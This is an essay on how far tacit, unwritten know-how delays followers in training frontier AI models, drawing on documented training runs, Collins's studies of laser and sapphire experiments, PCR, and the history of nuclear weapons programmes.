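# Does tacit knowledge slow the spread of the ability to train frontier AI models?

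## The question and the terms it needs

Tacit knowledge is know-how that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can. People learn it by working beside someone who has it, or rediscover it by trial and error. The philosopher Michael Polanyi and the sociologist Harry Collins made the idea familiar, and historians have used it to explain why some countries struggled to build weapons whose principles were public. In artificial intelligence (AI), a few companies train the strongest models, and a larger group of laboratories tries to match them. Much of the science is in print, so the question is how much longer these followers take because they lack know-how that no paper contains.

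A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at the time. General-purpose means that it can handle many kinds of task, from writing software to answering medical questions. Models lose the frontier label as more capable ones appear. *The Smol Training Playbook* (Hugging Face, 2025), a guide drawn from the company's own training work, estimates that two or three people with enough computing power could now carry out the main training stage for a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. Llama 3 is now far behind the frontier, so the estimate shows how hard it is to reach an old level of capability, not how hard it is to catch the leaders.

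### A training run from start to finish

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a computer applies to text to predict what comes next. A training run is the computation, often lasting weeks or months, that produces those numbers. Frontier companies publish little about their runs, so a weaker model with full documentation makes a better example. The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models (2026) released six such models in *K2-Horizon*, with their training data, code, logs and intermediate versions. The largest has about 375 billion weights. On most tests of coding and of multi-step computer work, it came first or second against four other open-weight models (models whose trained weights anyone can download) from around the same time.

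Engineers first gather web pages, computer code, mathematics and scientific writing, remove duplicates and junk, and cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The K2 Team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens in the main stage and generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the whole model family. Intuition is a poor guide to the right mixture of data. Hugging Face gives the example of scientific papers, which can make a small model worse because their style is so narrow, even though they look like ideal training material.

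The next choice is the architecture, the arrangement of calculations inside the model. Almost every laboratory uses some version of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Developers rarely design the details from scratch. For three of its smaller models, the K2 Team took the depth and width from Qwen3, an open-weight family by the Chinese company Alibaba. Small trial runs then help to settle the remaining choices. The K2 Team used one to test batch size, the amount of text a model processes between two adjustments of its weights. Halving it cut the prediction error on training text by 3 to 5 percent in three small models. On text held back from training, the gain shrank to about 1 percent or less, and in one of the models it disappeared. The trials didn't settle the question, so the team had to use its judgement before the expensive training run began, and it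 chose to halve the batch for the big model.

In pretraining, the model starts with random weights, reads a batch of text and predicts each next token, and the software adjusts the weights to reduce the error, called the loss. K2-Horizon's largest model went through this cycle 450,000 times, with about 34 million tokens in each batch. Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this process takes.

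At this scale, hardware fails and the loss sometimes jumps without warning, so the software saves a copy of the model at regular intervals. The K2 Team had to go back beyond the most recent copy 40 times while pretraining its largest model. The deepest rollback discarded 4,217 cycles, or about 1 percent of the run. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports similar trouble at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI with a model of 1.6 trillion weights. Rollbacks alone did not help for long, because the jumps came back. The laboratory's engineers found and published two remedies that worked, but left open why they work.

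Many laboratories add a shorter stage here, in which they train the model on more carefully chosen text and lengthen the passages it can take in at once. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens for this stage.

Post-training then turns a predictor of text into something people can use. It relies mainly on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the result, and the software strengthens behaviour that scored well. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and be a helpful assistant. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions of its largest model, for work such as search and scientific reasoning, merged them into one, and finished with training on worked examples. The whole stage took 13.3 days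 of computing. Post-training uses less compute than pretraining and far more human labour, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* a growing share of recent progress has come from it. If know-how is held mainly by people, this shift should make it more important.

Engineers evaluate a model throughout training because the loss alone can mislead. Partway through training one of its small models, the K2 Team saw the model's score on a broad knowledge test fall by about 28 percentage points while the loss stayed normal. The score had recovered by the next check. An engineer who sees such a drop has to decide whether to stop an expensive run or wait.

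### Running, adapting and training a model

To run a model, a user needs its weights and enough hardware. The weights of the largest K2-Horizon model take up 758 gigabytes and require a server with several specialised chips, while those of the smallest take up 2.2 gigabytes and fit on a phone. Once a developer publishes the weights, the ability to run a model spreads about as fast as people can download it.

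Adapting a model means training existing weights further on narrower material. This can be very cheap. Some researchers have produced highly capable models by training on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model, a technique known as distillation. Hugging Face advises anyone thinking of training a model to spend a few days adapting an existing one first. Even a long adaptation, on a trillion tokens, costs less than pretraining on ten trillion or more.

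The ability in question is training a model from scratch that performs as well as the leader's. "From scratch" means that the developer starts with random weights and carries out the entire training sequence. A follower may still borrow a published architecture, use free software and hire people who have done it all before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system this way at hundreds of millions of dollars. A laboratory that can only run and adapt existing models has to wait for someone else to release a better one, and is stuck if the releases stop.

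### Explicit knowledge, tacit knowledge and secrets

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi distinguished explicit from tacit knowledge in a study of nuclear weapons, and Alisa Carrigan's *Learning to build the bomb* (2007) adopted their definitions. Explicit knowledge can be set out in words, symbols or code, so that others can copy it without meeting its author. A bread recipe, for example, gives the amounts of flour and water and the oven temperature. Tacit knowledge is what the recipe leaves the baker to learn by feel, such as when dough has been kneaded enough. Most people learn this by working beside a baker or by spoiling a few loaves. A secret differs from tacit knowledge because its holder could write it down but chooses not to share it, as a bakery might with the spice mixture in its best-selling loaf. Someone who stole the list of spices would know the secret but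 would still have to learn how properly kneaded dough feels.

A training run involves explicit knowledge, secrets and tacit knowledge. The K2 Team's published table of batch sizes and learning rates (how far each adjustment moves the weights) is explicit knowledge. A laboratory's record of how far pretraining loss has fallen from one generation of models to the next is an example of a secret, and Kaplan notes that laboratories rarely share such data. OpenAI published its curve in November 2026 and Anthropic followed in December, after which any follower could read them. The closest thing to tacit knowledge in the K2 Team's account is judging how far to roll back the run. At one point the automatic system restarted the run from the same saved copy more than forty times, and training moved on only after it was restarted from a copy 500 cycles older. The team deliberately leaves that choice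 to an engineer, and its account gives no rule for making it.

Tacit knowledge includes both what nobody can write down and what nobody has written down yet. A baker's feel for dough is the first kind, and every new baker has to acquire it again. Carrigan describes an example of the second kind, in which Iranian engineers' uranium centrifuges kept destroying themselves. Technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, and traces of sweat and skin were enough to unbalance machines that turn at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. The engineers worked this out themselves after losing a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks. One written line about gloves would have prevented the problem, and once somebody writes that line, others don't have to rediscover it.

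### Why the answer matters

If know-how is hard to move, a leading laboratory can keep its lead even when its rivals have plenty of chips and can read every paper. If it moves easily, chips are the main barrier, and a lead lasts only as long as the leader has more of them. Governments are already acting on views about how easily know-how moves. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the United States has tightened controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China since October 2022, and in 2026 it required a licence before Anthropic could export its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. International access to the more widely used of the two resumed on 1 July.

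Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law may protect particular facts, but according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) they do not stop tacit expertise from spreading as researchers change jobs. The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, agrees that ideas spread but doubts that this lets a follower overcome a tenfold shortage of compute, partly because leaders copy followers too. Both positions could be right, since know-how might spread freely while followers still trail for lack of chips.

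The two barriers, chips and know-how, are also linked. Hugging Face describes training as learning by doing, and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than a team that trains one a year. This practice uses chips, and Epoch AI found that two Chinese followers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. A follower with few chips therefore gets less practice as well as smaller models, so chip controls may also slow the growth of its know-how.

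### What "slow" means

The replication lag is the time between a leader showing a capability and a follower matching it. Missing know-how can add months to this lag. DeepSeek-AI put its own lag at roughly three to six months, and Epoch AI measured an average of four months for the best open-weight models since January 2026. These lags also include the time needed to complete a new training run. In Epoch AI's illustration, that would take perhaps three months even for a follower that understood all of the leader's methods on the day of release.

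Tacit knowledge can also raise a follower's costs through failed attempts. Hugging Face restarted an 11-trillion-token training run after the first trillion tokens, paying for about a tenth of the work twice. A rich follower can absorb such losses, or run several attempts at once, and match the leader on the same date at a higher price. A short lag may therefore hide a large extra cost. A loss that is minor for a state programme could bankrupt a small company.

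Lastly, a follower may never succeed, either because it gives up or because its models keep falling below the mark. These cases are the hardest to count because few laboratories publish their failures, and Hugging Face complain that even reports on successful models describe only what worked. Anyone who studies only completed replications will miss the followers that failed, and will probably conclude that know-how is easier to acquire than it is.

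To judge the delay, we first have to distinguish tacit knowledge from secrets and from details that authors left out. Weapons programmes are useful benchmarks because several had the documents but lacked the experience. The next topics are the parts of a training run that nobody has written down and how fast know-how has spread. The evidence on its spread comes from past replications, staff who changed employers, open releases, and AI agents that may now do some of the work of experienced staff. Part of any lag is due to a shortage of compute, and that part must be subtracted before the rest can guide decisions about controls on chips, people, technical data and model weights.

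## Telling tacit knowledge from secrets and omissions

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick out a face they know among thousands but cannot explain how they do it. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, made the same point about skills. Someone who can ride a bicycle or swim may have no idea how they keep their balance or stay afloat. He thought this was in the nature of skill. A cyclist relies on many small movements while attending to the road, and Polanyi argued that people who focus entirely on one of the parts lose sight of its meaning.

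Polanyi also had a political reason to care about tacit knowledge. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* traces the idea to his fear that states, above all Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union, had endangered the freedom of science. If the know-how of research is too personal for any state to possess, only practising scientists can manage it. This argument is about who should run laboratories, and it includes no estimate of how long a competent outsider needs to pick up a skill.

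Polanyi's line also doesn't cover people who could tell but don't, whether because they are keeping a secret or because they didn't think the detail was worth mentioning. A follower whose copy doesn't work sees the same failure in each case.

### The TEA laser

The classic study of this problem is Collins (1974), *The TEA Set*. The sociologist Harry Collins followed physicists who were learning to build the TEA laser, which produces infrared light from carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure. The laser needs an electric discharge to spread evenly through the gas, but at that pressure the discharge tends to jump through as an arc, like a spark. The TEA laser avoids this with pulses too short for an arc to form, fired across the beam instead of along it. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, had one working in 1968 but kept it a military secret until 1970. The equipment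 cost between £500 and £2,000 and was mostly standard in laser laboratories, so money explains little of the trouble physicists had in building one. Anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days.

In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories, two government and five university, that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He asked each laboratory for the names of others, then checked for any he had missed by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, looking through grant applications and searching for papers that cited the original articles. These checks found no others. He interviewed the scientists at length and toured their laboratories, and later did the same at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. The laser suited his purpose because it was obvious when one worked.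 He recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that the beam was strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser. Collins charted twelve links through which the skill had passed. Four involved people moving long-term, such as for visiting fellowships or student placements. The other eight relied on visits and telephone calls, without anyone changing laboratories.

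Contact helped only if the person contacted had built a working laser. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made one work. Visitors to a successful laboratory often went home, failed, and had to telephone or travel again. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, but it did not work, and they gave up, unable to explain why.

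The most instructive failure concerned the electrodes, the shaped pieces of metal between which the discharge passes. The source laboratory supplied a set of equations for the shape and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found this impossible. Another British laboratory cut the shape roughly from templates and finished it with a file, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. The laboratory that failed had enough manual skill but had not been told that a rough shape would do. Collins estimated that it lost perhaps six months and £2,000 as a result. The university laboratories could have told one another, but they saw themselves as competitors and rarely did.

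Some evidence in the paper points the other way. Collins says in a footnote that the British defence laboratory, which he calls Grimbledon, and a French one were no more than six months behind Origin with the more complex version of the laser. This is in tension with his statement that every laboratory except Origin learned by contact. The footnote suggests that a strong laboratory can reinvent a device about as fast as a weaker one can learn it from others, although neither the British nor the French laboratory had thought of the simpler version.

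Authors also withheld information. A scientist at Origin told Collins that an article contains enough to prove the result but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Another physicist admitted to telling visitors "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The early articles were mostly claims to priority, so the failure of people who worked from them is partly evidence of poor or guarded writing. A later article gave much more detail, including scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory trying to follow it still began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances, and Collins published before he knew whether the laboratory succeeded. By 2021 he remembered the journals as containing very good information, a recollection that makes the case for tacit knowledge look stronger than it did in 1974.

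He cautioned at the time that the field was "probably untypically suitable" for his argument because it was so new that few of the scientists had learned its tricks as students. Among other technologies, too, a new one will have more unwritten know-how than an old one, but its stock will also shrink faster as people write things down.

### Why people leave things unsaid

Twenty-five years later Collins watched physicists pass on a harder skill. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) is about measuring how long a sapphire crystal keeps ringing after it is set vibrating. Physicists call this the quality factor, or Q, and they wanted crystals with a very high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. A group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for about 20 years, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured more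 than about 50 million.

The experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating and times the decay. Any energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air lowers the reading, so poor technique can be mistaken for poor sapphire. Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian colleague, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov came back in June 1999, and after another week they got a reading above 100 million. Learning the skill had taken about three weeks of working side by side, spread over a year.

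Collins distinguished five kinds of knowledge that such visits can pass on. Some is concealed, either because its holder wants to keep the tricks of the trade secret or because journals have no room for them. Some goes unsaid because two people focus on different things, which he calls mismatched salience. For example, the Glasgow group had been pumping air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before every run. Checkhov pumped for about half as long, because a rougher vacuum was good enough for everything except the final measurement, and he had no reason to think anyone needed to be told.

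Other knowledge has to be shown, and Collins calls it ostensive. For example, the thread needed a little grease. Too much made the crystal wobble and too little made the thread stick and slip, and the experimenters judged the right amount by looking at the band it left on the crystal. Knowledge is unrecognised when someone does an important thing without realising that it is important. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it behind his ear, and the Glasgow team learned by trial and error that only some people's skin worked. The last kind is knowledge that people use without knowing how, as when they speak their own language grammatically. Collins found none of this kind passing between Moscow and Glasgow, because the two groups already had the same scientific background.

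Collins's later book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), regrouped all this by what stops people from putting it into words. Relational tacit knowledge goes untold because of how people happen to deal with one another. They keep secrets, misjudge what a listener already knows, or have not yet noticed that a detail matters. Any piece of it could be written down, though never all of it at once.

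Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the limits of the human body. Polanyi worked out the rule for staying on a bicycle, which is that a rider who starts to fall should steer into a curve whose radius *r* is proportional to *v*²/*α*, where *v* is the speed and *α* the angle of lean. A learner cannot calculate fast enough to use the rule, but an engineer could program it into a machine. Collins suggests that on a small asteroid with almost no gravity, people would fall so slowly that they could ride by following the rule.

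Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a society. Someone who knows the rule against walking too close to others in the street must also know what counts as too close, which changes with the place and the crowd. Collins sees no foreseeable way of writing all of this down. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (Turner, 2013) argues that it is not a separate kind of tacit knowledge, and that an account of how people come to understand one another explains the same facts without it. The dispute matters most for machines that have to pass as members of a society, and less for technical tasks with checkable results, where the parties usually share a profession.

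Collins recalls in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that he had never heard of Polanyi when he submitted his 1974 paper on laser building, and that a referee told him he was writing about tacit knowledge. He now thinks that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational tacit knowledge. If so, the most famous case of tacit knowledge in science is largely a case of things that somebody could have written down.

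### Four questions to ask about missing know-how

We can apply these distinctions to a single missing piece of know-how by considering whether its holder, if asked for it, would refuse to share it, forget to mention it, not know that it matters, or be unable to put it into words.

| The holder would... | What the follower lacks | What gets round the obstacle | How it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuse to say it | a secret | a leak, a theft, a new employee, or a decision to publish | as fast as people can copy a document |
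| forget to say it | an omitted detail | a direct question or a short visit | after one conversation, or with a better manual |
| not know that it matters | an unrecognised detail | close observation, or experiments that vary one thing at a time | slowly and by luck, then as fast as text |
| be unable to say it | a skill | practice beside someone who has it, or a machine that replaces it | one learner at a time, until a machine exists |

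Collins counts secrets as tacit knowledge because a visitor can pick them up by observation, like any other trick. Forecasts of how fast know-how will spread should treat secrets separately from other tacit knowledge. One leak is enough to spread a secret, and a thief with no laboratory experience can carry it out on a memory stick. People who hold a secret also know what to protect, but they can't list a detail in a confidentiality agreement if nobody has noticed that it matters.

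Routine work can involve details that the person doing it doesn't notice. Zimmer (2026), in the *New York Times*, describes a technician, Charlie Low, who was well known for getting good results when extracting RNA from cells. The start-up Transfyr filmed her and found that she let one reaction run for 120 seconds instead of the protocol's 90 because she started her timer late. She didn't know she was doing this, and the extra time improved the experiment. An interview would never have uncovered it, but now others can learn it from one changed number in the protocol.

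The answer for a given detail can therefore change over time. Builders of the TEA laser at first did not know that the wires from the upper capacitors to the electrodes affected anything. Circuit diagrams do not show how long a wire is, so a builder working from one would leave the heavy capacitors on the bench, too far from the electrodes. Later the builders knew that these wires had to be "short", but how short was a matter of judgement. One physicist, Bob Harrison, made his wires short by his own standards, and his laser didn't work until he mounted the capacitors upside down in a steel frame. Once the theory was clear, anybody could read that the limit was 8 inches, or about 20 centimetres.

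Two things complicate the test. The holder may sincerely give the wrong answer, as the laboratory that insisted on precise electrodes seems to have done, in which case asking makes matters worse. The follower may also work without asking the holder. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported its own replication of the Russian sapphire results, using tungsten wire instead of silk. Independent rediscovery is possible whether the missing knowledge is tacit, secret or omitted, and how long it takes depends on the follower's experience and budget.

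### How a skill becomes a product

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies a chosen stretch of DNA in repeated cycles, each of which can double the number of copies. In the first protocol, according to *Single-Cell Isolation and Gene Analysis*, a worker heated the sample to 95°C for two minutes to separate the two strands of DNA, then cooled it to 37°C for two minutes while an enzyme built a new partner for each strand. The worker repeated this 20 to 27 times, adding fresh enzyme by hand in every cycle because the heat destroyed it. Dennis writes that each laboratory at first depended on one technician with "golden hands", whose training and experience made the technique work.

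The remedy came from bacteria that live in hot springs in Yellowstone National Park. They make an enzyme that survives near-boiling water. The developers of PCR purified it in three weeks of overtime, according to the case study *The effects of business practices, licensing, and intellectual property on development*. A technician could now put everything into the tube at the start, and a machine could do the rest by changing the temperature. *DNA polymerases as useful reagents for biotechnology* describes how the company Perkin-Elmer Cetus then sold the enzyme and other ingredients as a kit, along with a machine to run the cycles. A grant summary on Grantome, for a study of PCR that two sociologists did at the time, calls the result an easy-to-use "black box" for hospitals, forensic laboratories and researchers.

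Black-boxing means building a skill into a tool or a standard product, so that users no longer need the skill. With PCR, the new enzyme and the machine made most of the technicians' skill unnecessary, so nobody had to persuade them to explain it. This makes black-boxing the most important exception to the rule that skills spread one learner at a time. The TEA laser was also black-boxed when two Canadian firms began to manufacture it, and a British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own. Particle accelerators have been black-boxed too. Dennis notes that laboratories in the 1930s found it hard to build a cyclotron, an early type of accelerator, without hiring one of the inventor's students. Today a factory can order an accelerator from a supplier.

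Users of a black box still need some skill. In NIH's *PCR*, a page of blog posts by researchers at the US National Institutes of Health, one researcher complains that the reaction works only half the time. The skill of making the product also stays with the maker. A laboratory that owns a PCR machine can copy DNA, but it could not necessarily build the machine or purify the enzyme. Similarly, a company that downloads a model's weights can run the model without being able to train one.

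### When "tacit" is only a label for failure

A sceptic could complain that tacit knowledge can be used to explain any outcome, since a follower that fails can be said to have lacked it and one that succeeds to have acquired it. Zimmer gives an example of the harm this can do. In 1993 the psychologist Frances Rauscher and her colleagues reported that listening to Mozart temporarily improves people's scores on reasoning tests. Other researchers could not find the effect, and Rauscher replied that they lacked the skill to run the experiments. Researchers kept looking for years and found little evidence that the effect exists.

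The excuse worked because nobody could check independently who had run the experiment properly. Collins calls this the experimenters' regress. Judging whether an experiment was competent requires knowing the right result, which is what the dispute is about. He found this regress among early builders of gravitational-wave detectors, who could not agree on whether a good detector should detect anything. The laser builders did not have this problem, and people who train language models mostly do not either, because a model's test scores show whether it has caught up with another. When the outcome is visible, evidence can count against the claim that a group lacked the know-how.

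Missing skill can still be the wrong diagnosis when the material is at fault. Early in 1999 the Glasgow group spent three weeks on a piece of sapphire that Checkhov had left with them. They tried 20 ways of hanging it, never measured a quality factor above about 20 million, and had good reason to blame their technique. When they wrote to Checkhov, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had told them. The opposite suspicion, that the Russians owed their results to special crystals, faded when a piece of American-grown sapphire gave a similar reading.

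Tacit knowledge is a convincing explanation when the follower has the right materials, when contact with an experienced person helps but more documents do not, and when somebody can later identify at least part of what changed. The case of the TEA laser's wires meets all of these conditions. The case of the British group that gave up on its exact copy meets almost none of them, so its failure is best described as unexplained.

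It also matters who is claiming that knowledge is tacit. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, observes that people use the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge to fight labour disputes and defend professional independence. Experts are hard to replace if nobody can write down their skill, so they have a reason to describe it that way. Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, questions whether some of Collins's own examples support his conclusions. The electrode case is the least open to this sort of doubt, because we know what knowledge was missing and what it cost.

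To narrow the uncertainty, Collins suggests that experimenters who cannot explain a skill report how hard it was to acquire. He imagines a paper reporting that the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes around seven runs. A follower who has failed 30 times could then tell whether to carry on or look for a mistake. Among other things, the Glasgow physicists learned patience from Checkhov, who would vary a set-up by tiny amounts for days before he believed a low reading. Collins thinks scientists seldom publish such figures because admitting to difficulty looks like weakness. The K2 Team's count of its rollbacks is one of the few comparable figures for a large training run.

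## How long missing know-how delayed weapons programmes

One missing detail delayed a laser laboratory by about six months. Nuclear weapons programmes were thousands of times larger, and historians know roughly when each government began and when its first bomb exploded. Two governments started with a description of a bomb that had already worked, so we can see how much time the description saved.

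MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) combined these histories with interviews of nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. They asked whether the world could "uninvent" the bomb by letting the skill of designing it die out. That depends on how much of the skill is not recorded in documents.

### The first programme and its copies

The Americans underestimated how much work it would take to build an atomic bomb. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. By the spring of 1943 the physicists understood most of the nuclear physics they needed, but the engineering was much harder than they had expected.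 In 1944 they had to abandon one design because plutonium from full-scale reactors behaved differently from the tiny laboratory samples.

The table uses MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates for the five countries that had tested both an atomic bomb and the more powerful hydrogen bomb by the time they wrote.

| Country | Start | First atomic test | Years taken | Began by copying? | Personal contact with an earlier design team? | Further years to first hydrogen bomb test |
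|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | no | no | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | yes | no | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | yes | yes | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | no | no | 8 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | no | no | 3 |

Every follower took longer to build an atomic bomb than the Americans had, including the two that tried to copy the American one. In the second half of 1945, Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet bomb project, received a detailed diagram and description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British group at Los Alamos. Khariton's team was already working on its own design but decided that a copy was safer. He recalled that his staff still "had to do all the same calculations and experiments". Officials questioned his request for 70 people for the first design centre, but he ended up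 needing many times that number.

Much of the Soviet work was on things that a diagram doesn't contain. The country had to create an atomic industry, make specialised instruments and train people to use them. The scientists knew little about mass production, so in 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer joined as Khariton's deputy to take charge of that side. Fuchs's material and the official history that the American government published in 1945 gave the team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had. The team saved money and avoided dead ends, but it still had to go through most of the same steps.

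More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and after the United States ended the collaboration in 1946 they helped write a working manual from memory. They hoped it would spare them from repeating the American effort. A 1944 plan had assumed fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together, but by the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. The veterans could list the parts of the bomb but knew much less about how to make them. They had also left detailed experimental results in America, so British scientists had to repeat those experiments. In 1950 the team gave up on copying the American bomb exactly, because it planned to finish assembling the bomb in flight and feared an accident while doing so.

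Britain therefore took a year longer than the Soviet Union, although it had experienced people and the Soviet Union had none. We would expect the reverse from the case of the TEA laser, whose builders succeeded only after contact with someone who had made one work. Britain was probably slower because Stalin gave his project enormous priority, while Britain spent less on producing nuclear material and other parts of the British state were reluctant to release skilled staff. Differences this large can easily hide the effect of know-how, so we can learn little from the comparison about how much the British veterans helped.

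The Soviet Union gave China less help than it had promised. It agreed in 1957 to supply a prototype bomb but never did. Chinese colleagues remembered the two Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When the designers went home in 1960, they left behind shredded papers, some still legible and useful. China tested its first bomb four years later, after an effort involving several hundred thousand people.

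Dennis cites news reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs, but judges that this did little to speed up the programme. American officials quoted by MacKenzie and Spinardi thought the Pakistanis needed several years to master a design that had already worked in a Chinese test. If these accounts are right, the delay came mostly from learning to make the bomb. But they rest on press reports and official briefings, and Pakistan has published little that could confirm them.

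### Livermore's failed tests

The best evidence on design skill alone comes from the United States, where the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in September 1952. The laboratory could draw on the national stock of nuclear material, and staff with the right clearance could read everything Los Alamos had written down.

Livermore's first two tests, in the spring of 1953, were fizzles, meaning the chain reaction died out early. The first was so weak that it left the device's tower standing. A year later, the laboratory's first hydrogen bomb test released less than a tenth of the expected energy. Livermore had no successful test until March 1955, and it began to earn trust as a design organisation only in 1956.

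Livermore took two and a half years to get from its founding to its first success, partly because its staff lacked experience. The core of the new staff was about forty people from the University of California at Berkeley, around half of them physicists who had only recently finished their doctorates, and few of the staff had ever designed a weapon. Poor relations with Los Alamos made it difficult to collaborate face to face. Ambition also slowed the laboratory, because it had deliberately chosen to try novel materials rather than repeat what Los Alamos had done. Dennis emphasises the missing skill, while MacKenzie and Spinardi give more weight to this choice. Missing know-how delayed Livermore by less than two and a half years, since some of that time went on risky ideas and some on work that any designer would have had to do.

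### What the designers could not write down

By the 1980s American designers had computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines to predict how a weapon would behave. They still considered a prediction "pretty good" if the energy released in the test came within 25 percent of it. To make up for this imprecision, they relied on what they called judgement, a feel for which parts of a program to trust and which small changes would matter. For example, when a component was nicked or scratched, the factory reported it to the laboratory and a designer decided whether the part was still usable. The Livermore laboratory handled 150 to 200 such reports a month for each weapon system.

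One designer tried to put all of this into a classified textbook and failed because the subject was "too dynamic". The interviewees said a new designer with a background in the relevant physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Their estimates of how many good designers the country had in the late 1980s ranged from about 50 to 70.

These witnesses had an interest in stressing skills that people can learn only through tests, because most weapons staff opposed a ban on nuclear testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this problem but reply that the minority who favoured a ban also believed in the importance of judgement, as did the laboratories' computer specialists, who had reason to defend their programs. Most interviewees also had experience only of compact, advanced weapons, in which a small flaw can ruin the result. A new nuclear state would probably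 begin with simpler, bulkier designs, which tolerate larger flaws.

### Why the years cannot all be put down to know-how

Outside the United States, every first test up to 1995 seems to have worked. If skill had been the main obstacle, we would expect some of them to have failed, and MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that this counts against a strong version of their argument. Part of the explanation is that a failed test would have been too expensive. Producing the plutonium for the first American bombs cost about a billion dollars at the time, so Los Alamos had no reason to economise on design and testing. A programme in that position makes up for its inexperience before the first test by using more staff and taking more time.

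Nuclear material creates a bigger problem for measuring the delay. Every programme except Livermore had to produce its own while it was learning to design a bomb. At the peak of construction, 45,000 people were building reactors at one American site. Nobody knows how quickly the Soviet or British designers would have finished if they had already had the material. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore rule out any conclusion of the form "It takes x months or years to design a nuclear weapon."

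The last column of the table also weakens the case that missing know-how delays programmes. The Soviet Union, Britain and China moved from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had, and only France was slower. The interviewees were more confident that written knowledge is adequate for this step. A follower with an experienced team may have little trouble with the next generation of a technology, even if it struggled with the first.

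Later programmes also benefit from knowing that a weapon can be built. Doubts about whether a hydrogen bomb would work delayed the American programme, and later countries did not have those doubts. Many people in France thought that only a superpower could build an atomic bomb, until Britain tested one in 1952. The French government committed to building a weapon two years later.

Iraq's nuclear programme shows the limits of replacing skill with bought equipment. By the 1980s a government could buy computers, specialised software and precision instruments that earlier programmes had to build. Iraq bought a great deal of this, had a fairly large technical workforce and gave the project high priority from the mid-1970s, but it still had no bomb in 1991. Part of the delay came from an Israeli air raid in 1981, which disabled the reactor that was probably meant to supply its plutonium. A shortage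 of skilled people also held back both uranium production and design work. Dennis adds that Iraq was using a slow enrichment method that the Americans had used in the 1940s, so the programme would never have produced many bombs.

### Evidence that know-how was a weak barrier

Officials in Washington called the spread of nuclear weapons to an unknown number of countries the Nth country problem. In 1964 the Pentagon set up an experiment at Livermore to find out how hard it would be for another country to get the bomb. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), the laboratory chose three young physicists with doctorates because they knew nothing about weapons, and asked them to design an atomic bomb from unclassified sources. They could describe any test in writing, and anonymous weapons designers would calculate the result and send it back. The three worked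 part-time for three years and handed in their design in 1967. A Livermore designer later told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of about the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

If three part-timers could do this, secrecy about the design was a weak barrier. The result is much weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, because nobody built the bomb. The experiment therefore didn't test the manufacturing skills that had troubled the Soviet and British teams, and experienced designers supplied the test results. The physicists also knew that a bomb could work, which one of them pointed out was an advantage. Nautilus concludes that the limiting factor was access to plutonium or enriched uranium.

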